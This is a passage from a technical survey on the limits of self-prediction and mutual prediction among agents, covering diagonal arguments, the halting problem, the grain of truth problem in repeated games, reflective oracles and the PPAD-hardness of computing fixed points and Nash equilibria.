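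Further levels of self-monitoring also take few extra readings. Suppose the program stores the majority result of 11 readings in a second register, reads that register 11 times, stores the majority result in a third, and continues like this for ten levels. The chance of a mistake anywhere in the chain is at most about 0.3 percent. The robot with the 2-degree margin would have needed a motor 20 degrees above the threshold to reach ten levels.

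These figures assume that the errors are independent. If a broken connection makes every reading come out as 1, the program is wrong whenever the register holds a 0, and more readings will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Detecting such a fault takes a different kind of check, such as writing a known value into the register and reading it back.

Many of an agent's records combine a clear reading with an uncertain quantity, and Weatherson examines iterated knowledge in this case. In the example, an object weighs 830 grams, and a scale with a margin of error of 10 grams clearly reads 834. Weatherson tentatively concludes that the range a person can know extends from the reading in both directions by the margin plus the actual error, here 14 grams. On this account, the person knows that the object weighs between 820 and 848 grams. The range they know that they know is 810 to 858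 grams, and the third-level range is 800 to 868, so each level again widens the range by one margin on each side.

Weatherson prefers this to a rule that centers the range on the true weight, because under that rule the ranges grow exponentially. The third level would already extend from 732 to 904 grams, which seems absurdly wide for such a good measurement.

On either rule, how much a person knows depends on the actual error, which they can't see, but a probability doesn't have to depend on it. If a robot has a fixed model of how often its scale is off by each amount, it will assign the same probabilities to the possible weights whenever the scale reads 834 grams, whether the object weighs 830 grams or 840. The robot can therefore know those probabilities exactly, as long as it can read its registers, even though it can't know exactly what the object weighs. How good the probabilities are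 depends on the error model, which the robot can test by weighing objects whose weight it already knows.

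## The view that only contrived cases defeat self-prediction

Margins for error affect ordinary measurements, such as a robot's reading of its own charge, but a diagonal argument shows only that for each predictor we can build at least one case in which it fails. A delivery robot may never meet a machine that reads its forecasts and does the opposite, so its self-model could have this flaw and still be right every time the robot uses it.

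Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe a "black hole" phenomenon, in which all the difficulty of an unsolvable problem lies in a very small region and the problem is easy elsewhere. If self-prediction is like that, its exact limits hardly matter in practice.

### Scriven's avoider

Philosophers argued about such cases in the 1960s, with people in place of machines. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines someone who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything else at stake in the choice. He thinks this motive is common in cards, business, love and war. An avoider who knows everything the predictor knows can work out the prediction without being told it, and then do something else. Scriven concludes that even complete knowledge of the avoider would not be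 enough to predict the choice.

He also describes an experiment to show that he can defy any prediction. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing psychologist would also have to answer left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching the psychologist's answer. The chance that none of ten guesses matches is 1 in 1,024.

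Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that the argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations, although how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. If the avoider can do 1,000 steps of calculation before choosing, a predictor with a million steps can work out the choice. The avoider runs out of steps long before duplicating that work, so the prediction is correct. If the avoider has a billion steps, the predictor's million are too few, so it has to guess, and the avoider can work out the guess and defy it.

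Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some avoider it can't predict, but they deny that any one avoider could defeat every predictor, because that avoider would have to be able to calculate forever. Each of Legg's contrarian machines likewise defeats a particular predictor, but a more powerful predictor may predict it easily.

### Predictions from inside and outside

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, sets aside speed by giving the prediction directly to the device. Her example is a box that has a red light and a green light and always flashes the color it is predicted not to flash. A faster predictor does no better, because it still has to give the box its prediction before the box acts.

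An outside observer doesn't have this problem. Suppose a computer has to give the box a prediction by noon and is programmed to print "green" whenever it can't find a consistent answer. Anyone who knows the program can write "red" in a notebook and will be right, as long as the note never reaches the box. The computer can even store the correct answer in its own memory, but it can't give that answer to the box.

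The same distinction weakens Scriven's experiment. A silent psychologist could be right every time by predicting the opposite of each announced guess. Scriven replies that the avoider may want to defy the silent observer too, and may know what the observer knows. But he concedes that a person with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors, so if one observer predicts left and another predicts right, one of them will be correct.

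Ismael also argues that no predictor inside the world could have the information Laplace imagined. To be certain of what will happen here one second from now, it would need to know about everything within 300,000 kilometers, including places from which light hasn't yet arrived. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) disputes the broader conclusion that a deterministic universe is fundamentally unpredictable.

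How much this matters depends on how strongly a prediction affects its subject. According to Ismael, we can ignore the effect when we predict the tides, but it is very disruptive in social life, where voters and investors respond to forecasts. An agent that predicts itself can't easily avoid the effect, because it can treat the predicted decision as a reason to decide otherwise. Ismael thinks this is a better explanation for why people can't settle their choices by prediction than the lack of a fast method, which Lloyd emphasizes.

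The effect can also make self-prediction easier. When an agent asks what it will decide, any answer it settles on is correct, because settling on it is deciding. Self-prediction fails here only if the agent has some reason to defy its own prediction.

### An experiment that reads its own forecast

In August 2026, Wani and colleagues turned Wolpert's abstract limit into a finite experiment with an explicit deadline. Their paper is a design and contains no data. Let A be any deterministic predictor that always returns its forecast by a known time. Suppose that, within a single run, an experiment can run A on a complete description of that experiment and pass A's first bit to a control setting before the final measurement. Then there is an experiment C whose first recorded bit is

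X = 1 − A(C),

where A(C) is the first bit that A forecasts for C.

A compiler builds this experiment from A's code, and Kleene's recursion theorem lets the compiler give the controller the complete description it needs. In the single-photon version, the photon can take two paths that later recombine, and the controller selects which detector it reaches by setting the phase difference between the paths. If the forecast is 1, the controller chooses 0 degrees, sending the photon to the detector that records 0. If the forecast is 0, it chooses 180 degrees, sending the photon to the detector that records 1.

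If the controller needs a microsecond to get the forecast and set the phase, about 200 meters of optical fiber will delay the photon long enough. A predictor that takes a second would require 200,000 kilometers, so the optical version is practical only for very fast predictors. But the contradiction doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, and Wani and colleagues note that an ordinary reversible computation would be enough in principle.

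Real equipment sometimes sends the photon to the wrong detector, which makes the forecast right by accident. Among runs in which exactly one detector clicks, the chance of this is at most about

(1 − V)/2 + sin²(δ/2) + d(1 − η)/η.

Here V measures how cleanly the two paths interfere (from 0 to 1), δ is the phase error, η is the share of photons detected, and d is the chance of a false click. If V is 0.98, δ is 0.1 radians, η is 0.5 and d is one in 10,000, the forecast is right in at most 1.3 percent of these runs. Noise makes the forecast more accurate only by making the outcome more random. If V is 0, the photon is equally likely to reach either detector, and the forecast is right half the time.

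Wani and colleagues also describe a version for an error-corrected quantum computer. Its failure rate falls exponentially as the error-correcting code gets larger, provided that the hardware's error rate is below a threshold and the errors are not strongly correlated.

### Keeping the forecast out of the loop

Wani and colleagues call a controller "Gödel-safe" if nothing that depends on the description of the current run can influence a setting that affects that run's outcome. The controller can still respond to its sensors, and it can log analyses of its own program or use them in later runs. Engineers can enforce this by keeping the program in memory that the predictor can't read, or by not connecting the predictor to the controls. Wani and colleagues say existing real-time error correction for quantum computers already meets the condition because it reacts only to measurement data.

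Such a controller is less flexible. It can't check its own instruction queue and reschedule when the queue gets long, or check its load and adjust its parameters during a run, so its designers have to plan for the slowest case. If a calculation usually takes one microsecond but occasionally takes ten, they have to reserve ten every time.

Blocking the path removes the contradiction, but the predictor may still be wrong because it is too slow or lacks information. Indirect routes also have to be blocked. If a robot's forecast appears on a screen that its own camera can see, the forecast reaches the controls as sensor data. The Gödel-safe condition rules this out, but separate memories wouldn't.

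For an agent that plans, the condition is stricter than necessary. A robot that avoids the shortcut because it expects not to charge there is using a self-prediction to control its actions, which a Gödel-safe robot couldn't do during the same run. Yet nothing in this robot makes its forecast false. A prediction loop is a problem only if no forecast stays correct once the agent reacts to it. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but not necessary.

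### How common the hard cases are

Wani and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns the worst case and that a predictor may do well on the vast majority of ordinary tasks. The theorem doesn't establish whether it will. We can test the idea on the halting problem by counting the programs of each size and asking how many of them an algorithm can classify.

Hamkins and Miasnikov found an algorithm that succeeds on almost all programs for one common type of Turing machine. The machine has n states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. The tape has a left end but no right end, and the computation stops if the head moves off the left end.

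Suppose we fill in the table at random. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, each move is equally likely to go left or right, so the head follows a random walk, which is certain to reach the left end eventually. The head falls off on the first move in half of all programs, and within 100 moves in about 92 percent. With a million states, the machine has only about a 0.5 percent chance of returning to an earlier state within 100 moves.

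The algorithm therefore runs each program until it halts, falls off or returns to an earlier state, and gives up only in the last case. This takes at most n steps, and the share of programs it settles approaches 100 percent as n grows.

This is weak support for the view that hard cases are rare, because almost all these programs fall off the tape before doing anything interesting. The argument also fails if the tape has no ends. About 13.5 percent of programs are still easy in that case, because their tables never lead to the halt state. But Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, described it as an open question whether an algorithm could decide halting for almost all programs on such a tape.

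Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes an imaginary programming language called SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program consists of spaces, the program runs like ordinary C++, and otherwise it halts at once. The language can do everything C++ can, yet an algorithm that only checks for the spaces can tell whether almost any program halts. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result." The share of hard cases therefore depends on a language's syntax as well as on what its programs can do.

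Bienvenu and colleagues study languages without this kind of waste. In these languages, the shortest program for any output is about as short as in any other language. Every algorithm gets wrong or leaves undecided at least some fixed share of the programs, however long they are, even if the algorithm can toss coins.

The proof uses the number of halting programs of up to n bits, which has no description much shorter than n bits. An algorithm with few errors would give a good estimate of this number. Each halving of its error rate would shorten the correction needed to get the exact number by about one bit, so with an error rate close enough to zero, the algorithm and the correction together would form an impossibly short description.

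Valmari proves a similar result for C++ programs without comments, paired with input files. He considers testers that may answer "I don't know" but never answer wrongly. For each such tester, the share of cases it can't settle stays above some positive constant once the cases are large enough.

But that number can be extremely small. The proof constructs a program that works against the tester, and if this program is m bytes long, the guaranteed share is 1 in 256ᵐ⁺¹. For a program of 1,000 bytes, that is about one in 10²⁴¹¹. The theorem therefore shows that hard cases never disappear, but it gives no reason to expect to meet one. Engineers also usually try to write robot programs whose behavior they can predict, rather than filling a file with random bytes.

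### When someone looks for the rare cases

Cases that almost never arise by chance can be common if someone benefits from producing them. An opponent who has the predictor's code doesn't need to search for such a case, because the compiler that Wani and colleagues describe turns any predictor into an experiment that defeats it. The self-referential program inside that experiment is longer than the predictor by only a fixed amount, and the experiment runs quickly if the predictor does.

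The predictor's owner can add the failing case to a list of exceptions. Valmari uses this trick to show that no program is hard for every halting tester. But the amended predictor fails on a new case, which the compiler can build just as easily.

Secrecy is a better defense, because to defeat a forecast the opponent has to know it, or be able to work it out, in time to react. Scriven advises predictors with secret information about an opponent to save it until a lot is at stake, since using it tends to give it away. That advice is of little use to an agent predicting itself, because it can usually read its own forecasts.

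An agent can also run into the rare cases without any opponent, by searching for the best plan. Suppose a delivery robot compares 1,000 routes, each worth 6 points. Its self-model scores 990 of them correctly. For the other ten, the model wrongly predicts that the robot will stop to charge, and so scores them at 10 points. The model is correct for 99 percent of the routes, but the robot always picks one of the ten that the model gets wrong. If it compared only ten routes chosen at random, it would make this mistake about 10 percent of the time.

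## Whether consistent prediction is possible among agents that predict each other

Two agents can create a prediction loop just by wanting different outcomes, without a machine that reads forecasts. In a game of matching pennies, Anna wins a dollar from Ben if their coins show the same side and pays him a dollar if they don't. If she can guess his choice 60 percent of the time, she wins 20 cents a round on average, so he has a reason to choose differently. Anna has the same reason if Ben can guess her choices.

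In William Goldman's novel *The Princess Bride*, Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley expects him to think. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that this is a game of matching pennies.

Friends can get into a loop too. If a phone call drops, exactly one person should call back, but two people who reason alike will both call or both wait. There is no such loop when two drivers each keep to the side they expect the other to use, because their predictions come true. Nor is there one in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so predicting the other's move doesn't change the choice. Loops therefore arise in ordinary situations, but mainly where agents compete or need to do different things.

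A player's prediction can change the opponent's behavior even if the player never announces it. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, explain that a player who acts on a prediction gives the opponent new evidence, and the opponent may then do something else.

In matching pennies, the loop ends if both players toss fair coins. Each can then correctly predict that the other will play heads with probability 1/2, and neither can gain by switching strategies. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. It is less clear whether players who don't know each other's strategies can learn to reach one.

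### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who assign probabilities to their opponents' possible strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and choose the best reply to their beliefs. They proved that in a repeated game such players learn to predict each other and come close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that their beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means each player gives some positive probability, even a tiny one, to what the others are really doing. If that probability is one in a million, the player's total excess surprise is at most about 20 bits, however long the game lasts.

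The difficulty is that the other players are also choosing best replies to their own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. A single Nash equilibrium is a trivial solution, because players who already expect it have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too big, because no prior can assign positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies.

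Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in which consistent prediction is possible. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 2 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. Each believes that the other is using a grim-trigger strategy, which cooperates until round t or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. There is one such strategy for each t, plus one that never defects first.

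The best reply to any beliefs about this class is also in the class. Once either player has defected, each expects the other to always defect, so defecting is best. Until then, both have always cooperated, and each only has to decide when, if ever, to defect. For example, a reasonably patient player who is sure that the other will first defect in round 5 should defect in round 4. Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or, after some round, both defecting forever.

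However, Leike and colleagues note that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may then want to offer cooperation again in case the other forgives, but no strategy in the class defects first and later makes such an offer. We could add one that does, but enlarging the class can change the best replies, as with Self-AIXI's model of its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that with two players, adding strategies this way may never end.

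### Nachbar's evil twins

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that in many games no set of strategies can meet all of the following conditions. (Wyeth and colleagues call the third one purity.)

- **Learnability:** if both players use strategies from the set, each learns to forecast the other's next move almost as well as if they knew the other's strategy.
- **Caution and symmetry:** if a strategy is in the set, so are trivial variations on it, such as the one that swaps heads and tails, and the players consider the same kinds of strategy possible for each other.
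- **Purity:** for every strategy in the set that randomizes, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives at least some fixed probability, such as 1 percent.
- **Consistency:** each player has a nearly best reply to their own beliefs among the strategies that the other considers possible.

A simple example meets every condition except consistency. Suppose Anna and Ben are each certain that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and consider every bias equally likely at first. Purity holds because the possible coins include one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. If Ben plays heads in six of the first ten rounds, Anna gives heads a probability of 7/12 in the next round. Her best reply is to play heads for certain, and Ben's best reply to his own beliefs is usually also to play one side for certain. So neither is tossing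 a coin with a fixed bias, as the other believes. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain of being the more sophisticated one.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any deterministic strategy that Anna might use in matching pennies, caution and symmetry ensure that the strategies she considers possible for Ben include one that predicts her every move and plays the opposite. If Ben used it, then by learnability Anna would come to predict his moves and see that her strategy was losing every round. Her strategy therefore can't be a best reply to her beliefs. In the phone call game, the evil twin is a copy of the player's own strategy, because two people who use the same strategy always fail to coordinate.

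Purity extends the argument to strategies that randomize. If a randomizing strategy is nearly a best reply, so is a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the randomizing one plays with reasonable probability. But the deterministic strategy has an evil twin, so neither strategy can be nearly a best reply.

The theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. This kind of inconsistency doesn't arise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cares mostly about the present can always defect.

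Norman (2022) objects that the learnability condition is too strong. Players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set, and under this weaker condition rational learning is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games.

### Payoffs that nobody else knows

Foster and Young reach a similar conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. They change the prizes in matching pennies to snacks, so neither player knows how much the other values winning or minds losing. Suppose Ben values the coke he can win with tails at 80 cents and the chips he can win with heads at 120 cents. If both play heads, he loses and buys Anna an ice cream, which he minds as much as losing 150 cents. If both play tails, he loses and buys her a milk shake, which he minds as much as losing 250 cents.

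If Anna plays heads with probability p, then heads is worth 120 − 270p cents to Ben and tails is worth 330p − 250. The two are equal only if p is exactly 37/60 (about 0.6167). At any other value, a perfectly rational Ben always plays the side worth more to him. If he valued the coke at 81 cents, the break-even point would move to about 0.6156.

For now, suppose that both players care only about the present round. They can't both play a definite side and both predict well, because the one who was about to lose would switch. So at least one of them must be randomizing, which requires being indifferent between the two sides. But Ben's prediction depends on the moves so far and his initial beliefs about Anna, so after any number of rounds he could have reached only finitely many predictions. If his tastes are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that one of these predictions makes him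 indifferent is zero, so in every round at least one player predicts badly.

Foster and Young's theorem extends this to players who care about the future. It covers games made by adding small random changes to the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium mixes all the actions. For almost all such changes, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between their forecasts and the opponent's real probabilities approaches zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

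The proof begins by assuming that both players predict well. Neither can then expect to win much, because one player's gain nearly equals the other's loss and either could roughly break even by tossing a coin. But a player facing a predictable opponent would expect to win. So both must randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact indifference that has probability zero.

An outside observer might not notice any failure of prediction. If both players of ordinary matching pennies expect the other's past frequencies to continue and choose accordingly, each player shows heads half the time in the long run.

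Whether this counts as a failure also depends on what Ben is trying to predict. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that when players lack information about each other, the right concept is an equilibrium of their beliefs, not of their true strategies. Suppose Anna's tastes are equally likely to make her certain to play heads or certain to play tails. Ben's forecast of 1/2 is then calibrated over the opponents he might be facing, but wrong about the one he has. Foster and Young accept that such forecasts may be the best possible, but argue that they are far from correct for almost every actual opponent.

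### How a reflective oracle avoids both results

Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem using the class of all strategies that programs can carry out with access to a reflective oracle. Such an oracle may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The class contains every ordinary computable strategy, a mixture of all its own members, and a best reply to that mixture. If two actions are exactly equally good, the oracle's answer determines which one this best reply takes, which is how randomness enters the game.

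The class satisfies learnability, caution, symmetry and consistency, but not purity. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that purity fails, and this failure removes an obstacle to prediction. They list all the programs that can use the oracle and define a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the move program number t is more likely to make, then makes the other move. If program t is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the strategy never makes that program's move in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually makes a move to which this strategy gives probability zero.

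Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because programs can only use payoffs they can compute. Even with the oracle, only countably many payoffs are computable, so their total probability under a continuous distribution is zero. The theorem allows exceptions of probability zero, so the two results are compatible. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value by how it assigns the missing probability of programs that never halt.

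Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to any computable repeated game in which the players know their own payoffs and see every move. If each player believes that the others follow the mixture, and chooses a best reply from the class, then for every ε above zero there is almost surely a round after which play stays within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In matching pennies, players who give future payoffs almost no weight end up close to tossing fair coins. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes or determine which equilibrium the players reach if there are several.

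Players need a different method for unknown games. Leike and colleagues note that a best-replying Bayesian may never learn that an action is safe, because it keeps avoiding the action in case it causes a permanent loss. A player using Thompson sampling explores more. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again.

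Players who do this don't need to know the rules or even that other players exist. For every ε, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 over time. This guarantee is weaker than the one for known games, because lapses can continue forever as long as they become rarer. It also covers only future rewards, so a robot that has wrecked itself while exploring counts as playing a best reply, because its actions can no longer change its rewards. Some of these strategies are limit-computable.

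### What the escape depends on

Foster and Young's limit depends on exact optimization. If Anna plays heads with probability 0.616, Ben gains only 0.4 cents by choosing the better side. A player who ignores differences of half a cent can then randomize, and the step in the argument that rules out prediction fails. Rounding has a similar effect. If each player's break-even point can take only 1,000 values, there are a million combinations. After ten rounds there are 1,048,576 possible histories, enough in principle for a different pair of predictions to fit each combination. Both changes remove this obstacle, but neither guarantees that the players will learn to predict each other.

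Nachbar's limit is more robust, because the theorem allows for both nearly best replies and randomization. It covers the set of all strategies that ordinary programs can carry out with a source of random bits. This set satisfies purity because, when there are two moves to choose from, a program can calculate another program's probabilities and always pick a move whose probability is above 1/3. Avoiding the limit while keeping such a rich set takes something like the oracle's coin tosses, whose odds no ordinary program can always calculate.

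The players also have to share the oracle. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each asks an oracle whether the other will keep left, then keeps to the side the oracle predicts. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent if both robots use it, and so is one that always answers no. But if each robot has its own oracle, and one answers yes while the other answers no, the robots collide.

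The shared oracle therefore works like a convention that the players adopted before the game. Nachbar concluded that consistent learning requires building a kind of equilibrium assumption into the players' beliefs, and the oracle supplies one. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that sharing an oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Their result proves that rich beliefs and accurate mutual prediction are compatible in principle, but it doesn't show how independently designed agents could achieve both.

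Such agents can still predict each other if they consider fewer possibilities. Two players who expect only fair coin tosses from each other, and toss fair coins, will make correct forecasts forever. But neither would learn anything if the other began to play heads every time. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* proposes partial models as another solution, with which an agent would need to be right about only some features of its opponent's behavior.

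### Equilibria among agents that predict themselves

The definition of a Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed when one player switches. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own actions as evidence about agents that resemble them, so they don't assume that the others would carry on as before if they switched.

Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how the others' choices correlate with its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on what would follow from actions that none of them takes. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between identical copies can be an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium.

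Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the present round. Each initially assigns a 10 percent probability to the other being a copy. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better only if this probability exceeds 1/2, so both defect. A copy is certain to make the same moves, while an unrelated opponent might have had only a 10 percent chance of matching them so far. The probability of a copy is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53 percent, so both agents start to cooperate and never stop. But if 20 percent of unrelated opponents would defect forever against a defector, the probability never rises above 36 percent, and the copies defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and the agents' initial beliefs determine which one they reach.

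In repeated games, embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come within any ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided that they never rule out any history. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to an embedded equilibrium only for agents that all start with the same mixture of possible universes. As with the shared oracle, this stronger result depends on something the agents have in common from the start.

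Correct mutual prediction guarantees much less if the agents also have to learn what their actions are worth. In that case, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, and the same is true of the corresponding version of Nash equilibrium. For example, two delivery robots might both stay at the depot forever because each believes that leaving would be a disaster. Each correctly predicts that both will stay, but because neither leaves, neither observes anything that could correct its belief about leaving.

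## What it costs to compute a consistent self-prediction

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a consistent prediction exists but gives no method for finding it. For a single yes-or-no event, finding one takes little computation. Suppose a delivery robot forecasts the probability that it will charge tonight, and it can work out what the real probability would be after any given forecast. If the real probability varies continuously with the forecast, the robot can search by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. It tests the midpoint, then keeps the upper half if that forecast is too low or the lower half if it is too high. After twenty tests, the interval is about a millionth wide.

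The cost rises steeply when forecasts concern programs that may never halt, or when several forecasts depend on one another.

### Answers that settle without warning

Reflective oracles answer questions about programs that may never halt, and some of these oracles are limit-computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* contrasts limit-computability with estimability, a stronger property. A program can approximate an estimable quantity to any precision chosen in advance, but a quantity that is merely limit-computable only to "arbitrary but unknown precision."

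The halting problem shows the difference. An observer can guess whether a program halts by running it for t steps at stage t, guessing no until it halts and yes after that. The guess changes at most once and is always right eventually, but a no at any given stage may be wrong. One Turing machine with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape before halting, so the observer would guess wrong for the first 47 million stages.

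By the limit lemma, a classical theorem, a program can answer a family of yes-or-no questions in the limit, meaning that its guess for each question eventually settles on the right answer, exactly when a program with a halting oracle can answer them outright. The program with the oracle can check whether the guess ever changes after stage 1, then after stage 2, and so on, until it reaches a stage after which the guess never changes. Conversely, a program without the oracle can replace each oracle query with a check of whether the program in question halts within t steps, and rerun the computation with larger and larger t. The computation with the real oracle makes only finitely many queries before it finishes, so once t is large enough, all the replies are correct.

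Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, uses the lemma to distinguish converging on an answer from computing when to stop. If a program could compute a stage after which its guess never changes, it could wait until that stage and output the guess, so the question would be computable. The same follows if the program can only compute a stage at which the guess is right, even if the guess changes later. Lu also proves that no program can certify, for every converging sequence of guesses, that the sequence has settled, even if each sequence changes at most once.

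This applies to reflective oracles. No program can calculate all of an oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, so an agent searching for one has no general way to tell when its provisional answers are even that accurate.

An agent could stop computing once its answers have stayed the same for a long time. This rule is an ordinary program, so it must fail on some questions, though it may work well on a restricted family of them. Lu tested a similar rule on learners that could stop consulting a teacher once their predictions were stable. In one setting, 193 of 600 learners stopped with an error rate above the permitted 2 percent. Rare inputs caused these failures, because a learner's predictions can be stable but wrong on inputs it has hardly seen.

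### Several forecasts at once

If every program has a deadline, the halting problem no longer arises, but finding a consistent prediction may still take a long time. Suppose the robot has to forecast the probability that it will charge and the probability that it will take the shortcut, and each forecast affects both events. Testing a pair of forecasts might show that the first is too low and the second too high, but this doesn't rule out any half of the square of possible pairs. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that a method that can only test forecasts may need exponentially many tests, even when there are only two quantities to forecast.

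An agent that has its own source code can do more than test forecasts. Computer scientists use a class called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991, to describe how hard the problem is for such an agent. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes PPAD as a class of problems that must have solutions because of a specific combinatorial principle.

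A building with 2ⁿ rooms illustrates the principle. Each room has at most one entrance and one exit, and each exit leads to another room's entrance. A visitor starts in a room with an exit but no entrance. The visitor can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need an extra entrance, so the visitor must eventually reach a dead end, a room with no exit. The problem is to find a dead end, given a short program that lists any room's neighbors. If n is 100, the program may fit on a page while the walk passes through as many as 10³⁰ rooms. Nobody knows a method that always finds a dead end in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the program's length.

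PPAD contains the search problems that a fast program can translate into this one. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is one of the hardest in the class, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

To find an approximate fixed point, we can divide the space of forecasts into tiny triangles and color each corner by the direction in which the reaction moves that forecast. Sperner's lemma guarantees a triangle with corners of all three colors. The reaction moves these nearby corners in conflicting directions, so if it is continuous, it can hardly move them at all, and each corner is an almost correct forecast. A path from triangle to triangle leads there, just as the walk leads to a dead end. Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete in three dimensions and even in two, as Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) recount in *Settling the Complexity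 of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*.

With two forecasts, this difficulty appears only at very high precision. A grid with 100 values for each forecast has only 10,000 points, which a computer can check almost instantly. With 50 forecasts, a grid with 100 values for each has 10¹⁰⁰ points, which is too many to check.

Similar results hold for Nash equilibria, where agents' predictions of one another are consistent. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four or more players when only exponentially small errors are allowed. Chen and colleagues extended the result to two players and to much larger errors. If each player has n actions, the problem is PPAD-complete for an error of n⁻ᶜ, for any fixed c above zero. With 1,000 actions and c equal to 1, the error is one thousandth. Finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three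 or more players appears to be harder than any problem in PPAD, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018).

Finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is easier if the permitted error ε stays fixed as the game grows. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta tries only strategies that mix a small number of actions, and takes about N^((log N)/ε²) steps for N actions, ignoring a constant in the exponent. Halving the error makes the exponent four times as large, so N¹⁰ steps become N⁴⁰. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that for some fixed error no algorithm does much better, assuming that it takes exponential time to solve End-of-the-Line, the problem of starting at one end of a path in an exponentially large graph and finding another path end. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate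 Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed, with one further assumption, that the factor of 1/ε² in the exponent is essentially unavoidable as the error shrinks.

Preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude report refutations of the better-known exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the reported savings in computing time don't directly contradict the PPAD version. Under that version, they prove that no fixed error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every number of players. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so an error of 1 guarantees nothing. For two players, the best polynomial-time guarantee is an error of about 0.31.

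### Why hedging everywhere isn't enough

A generalized circuit resembles a self-model more closely than a game does. It is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each of which must roughly equal a simple function of at most two others, such as their sum. The numbers can depend on one another in a circle, as the robot's forecasts about charging and the shortcut do.

For example, three numbers might form a ring in which each is 1 minus the one before. No choice of 0s and 1s works, but setting all three to 1/2 does. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pure-Circuit* that if a circuit contained only basic logical operations that need not give a definite output when an input is unclear, leaving every value undecided would always solve it. The problem becomes hard only with two additions. First, the logical operations must give a definite output whenever one definite input settles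 it, as a single 0 settles "A and B." Second, the circuit must include a component with two outputs that copies a definite input to both and otherwise makes at least one of them a definite 0 or 1.

Two robots that read the same forecast can supply such a component. One acts if the forecast is above 1/3, and the other if it is above 2/3. No forecast is close to both thresholds, so at least one robot's action is definite even if both misread the forecast slightly. So a self-model full of middling probabilities can't stay consistent if definite decisions depend on it.

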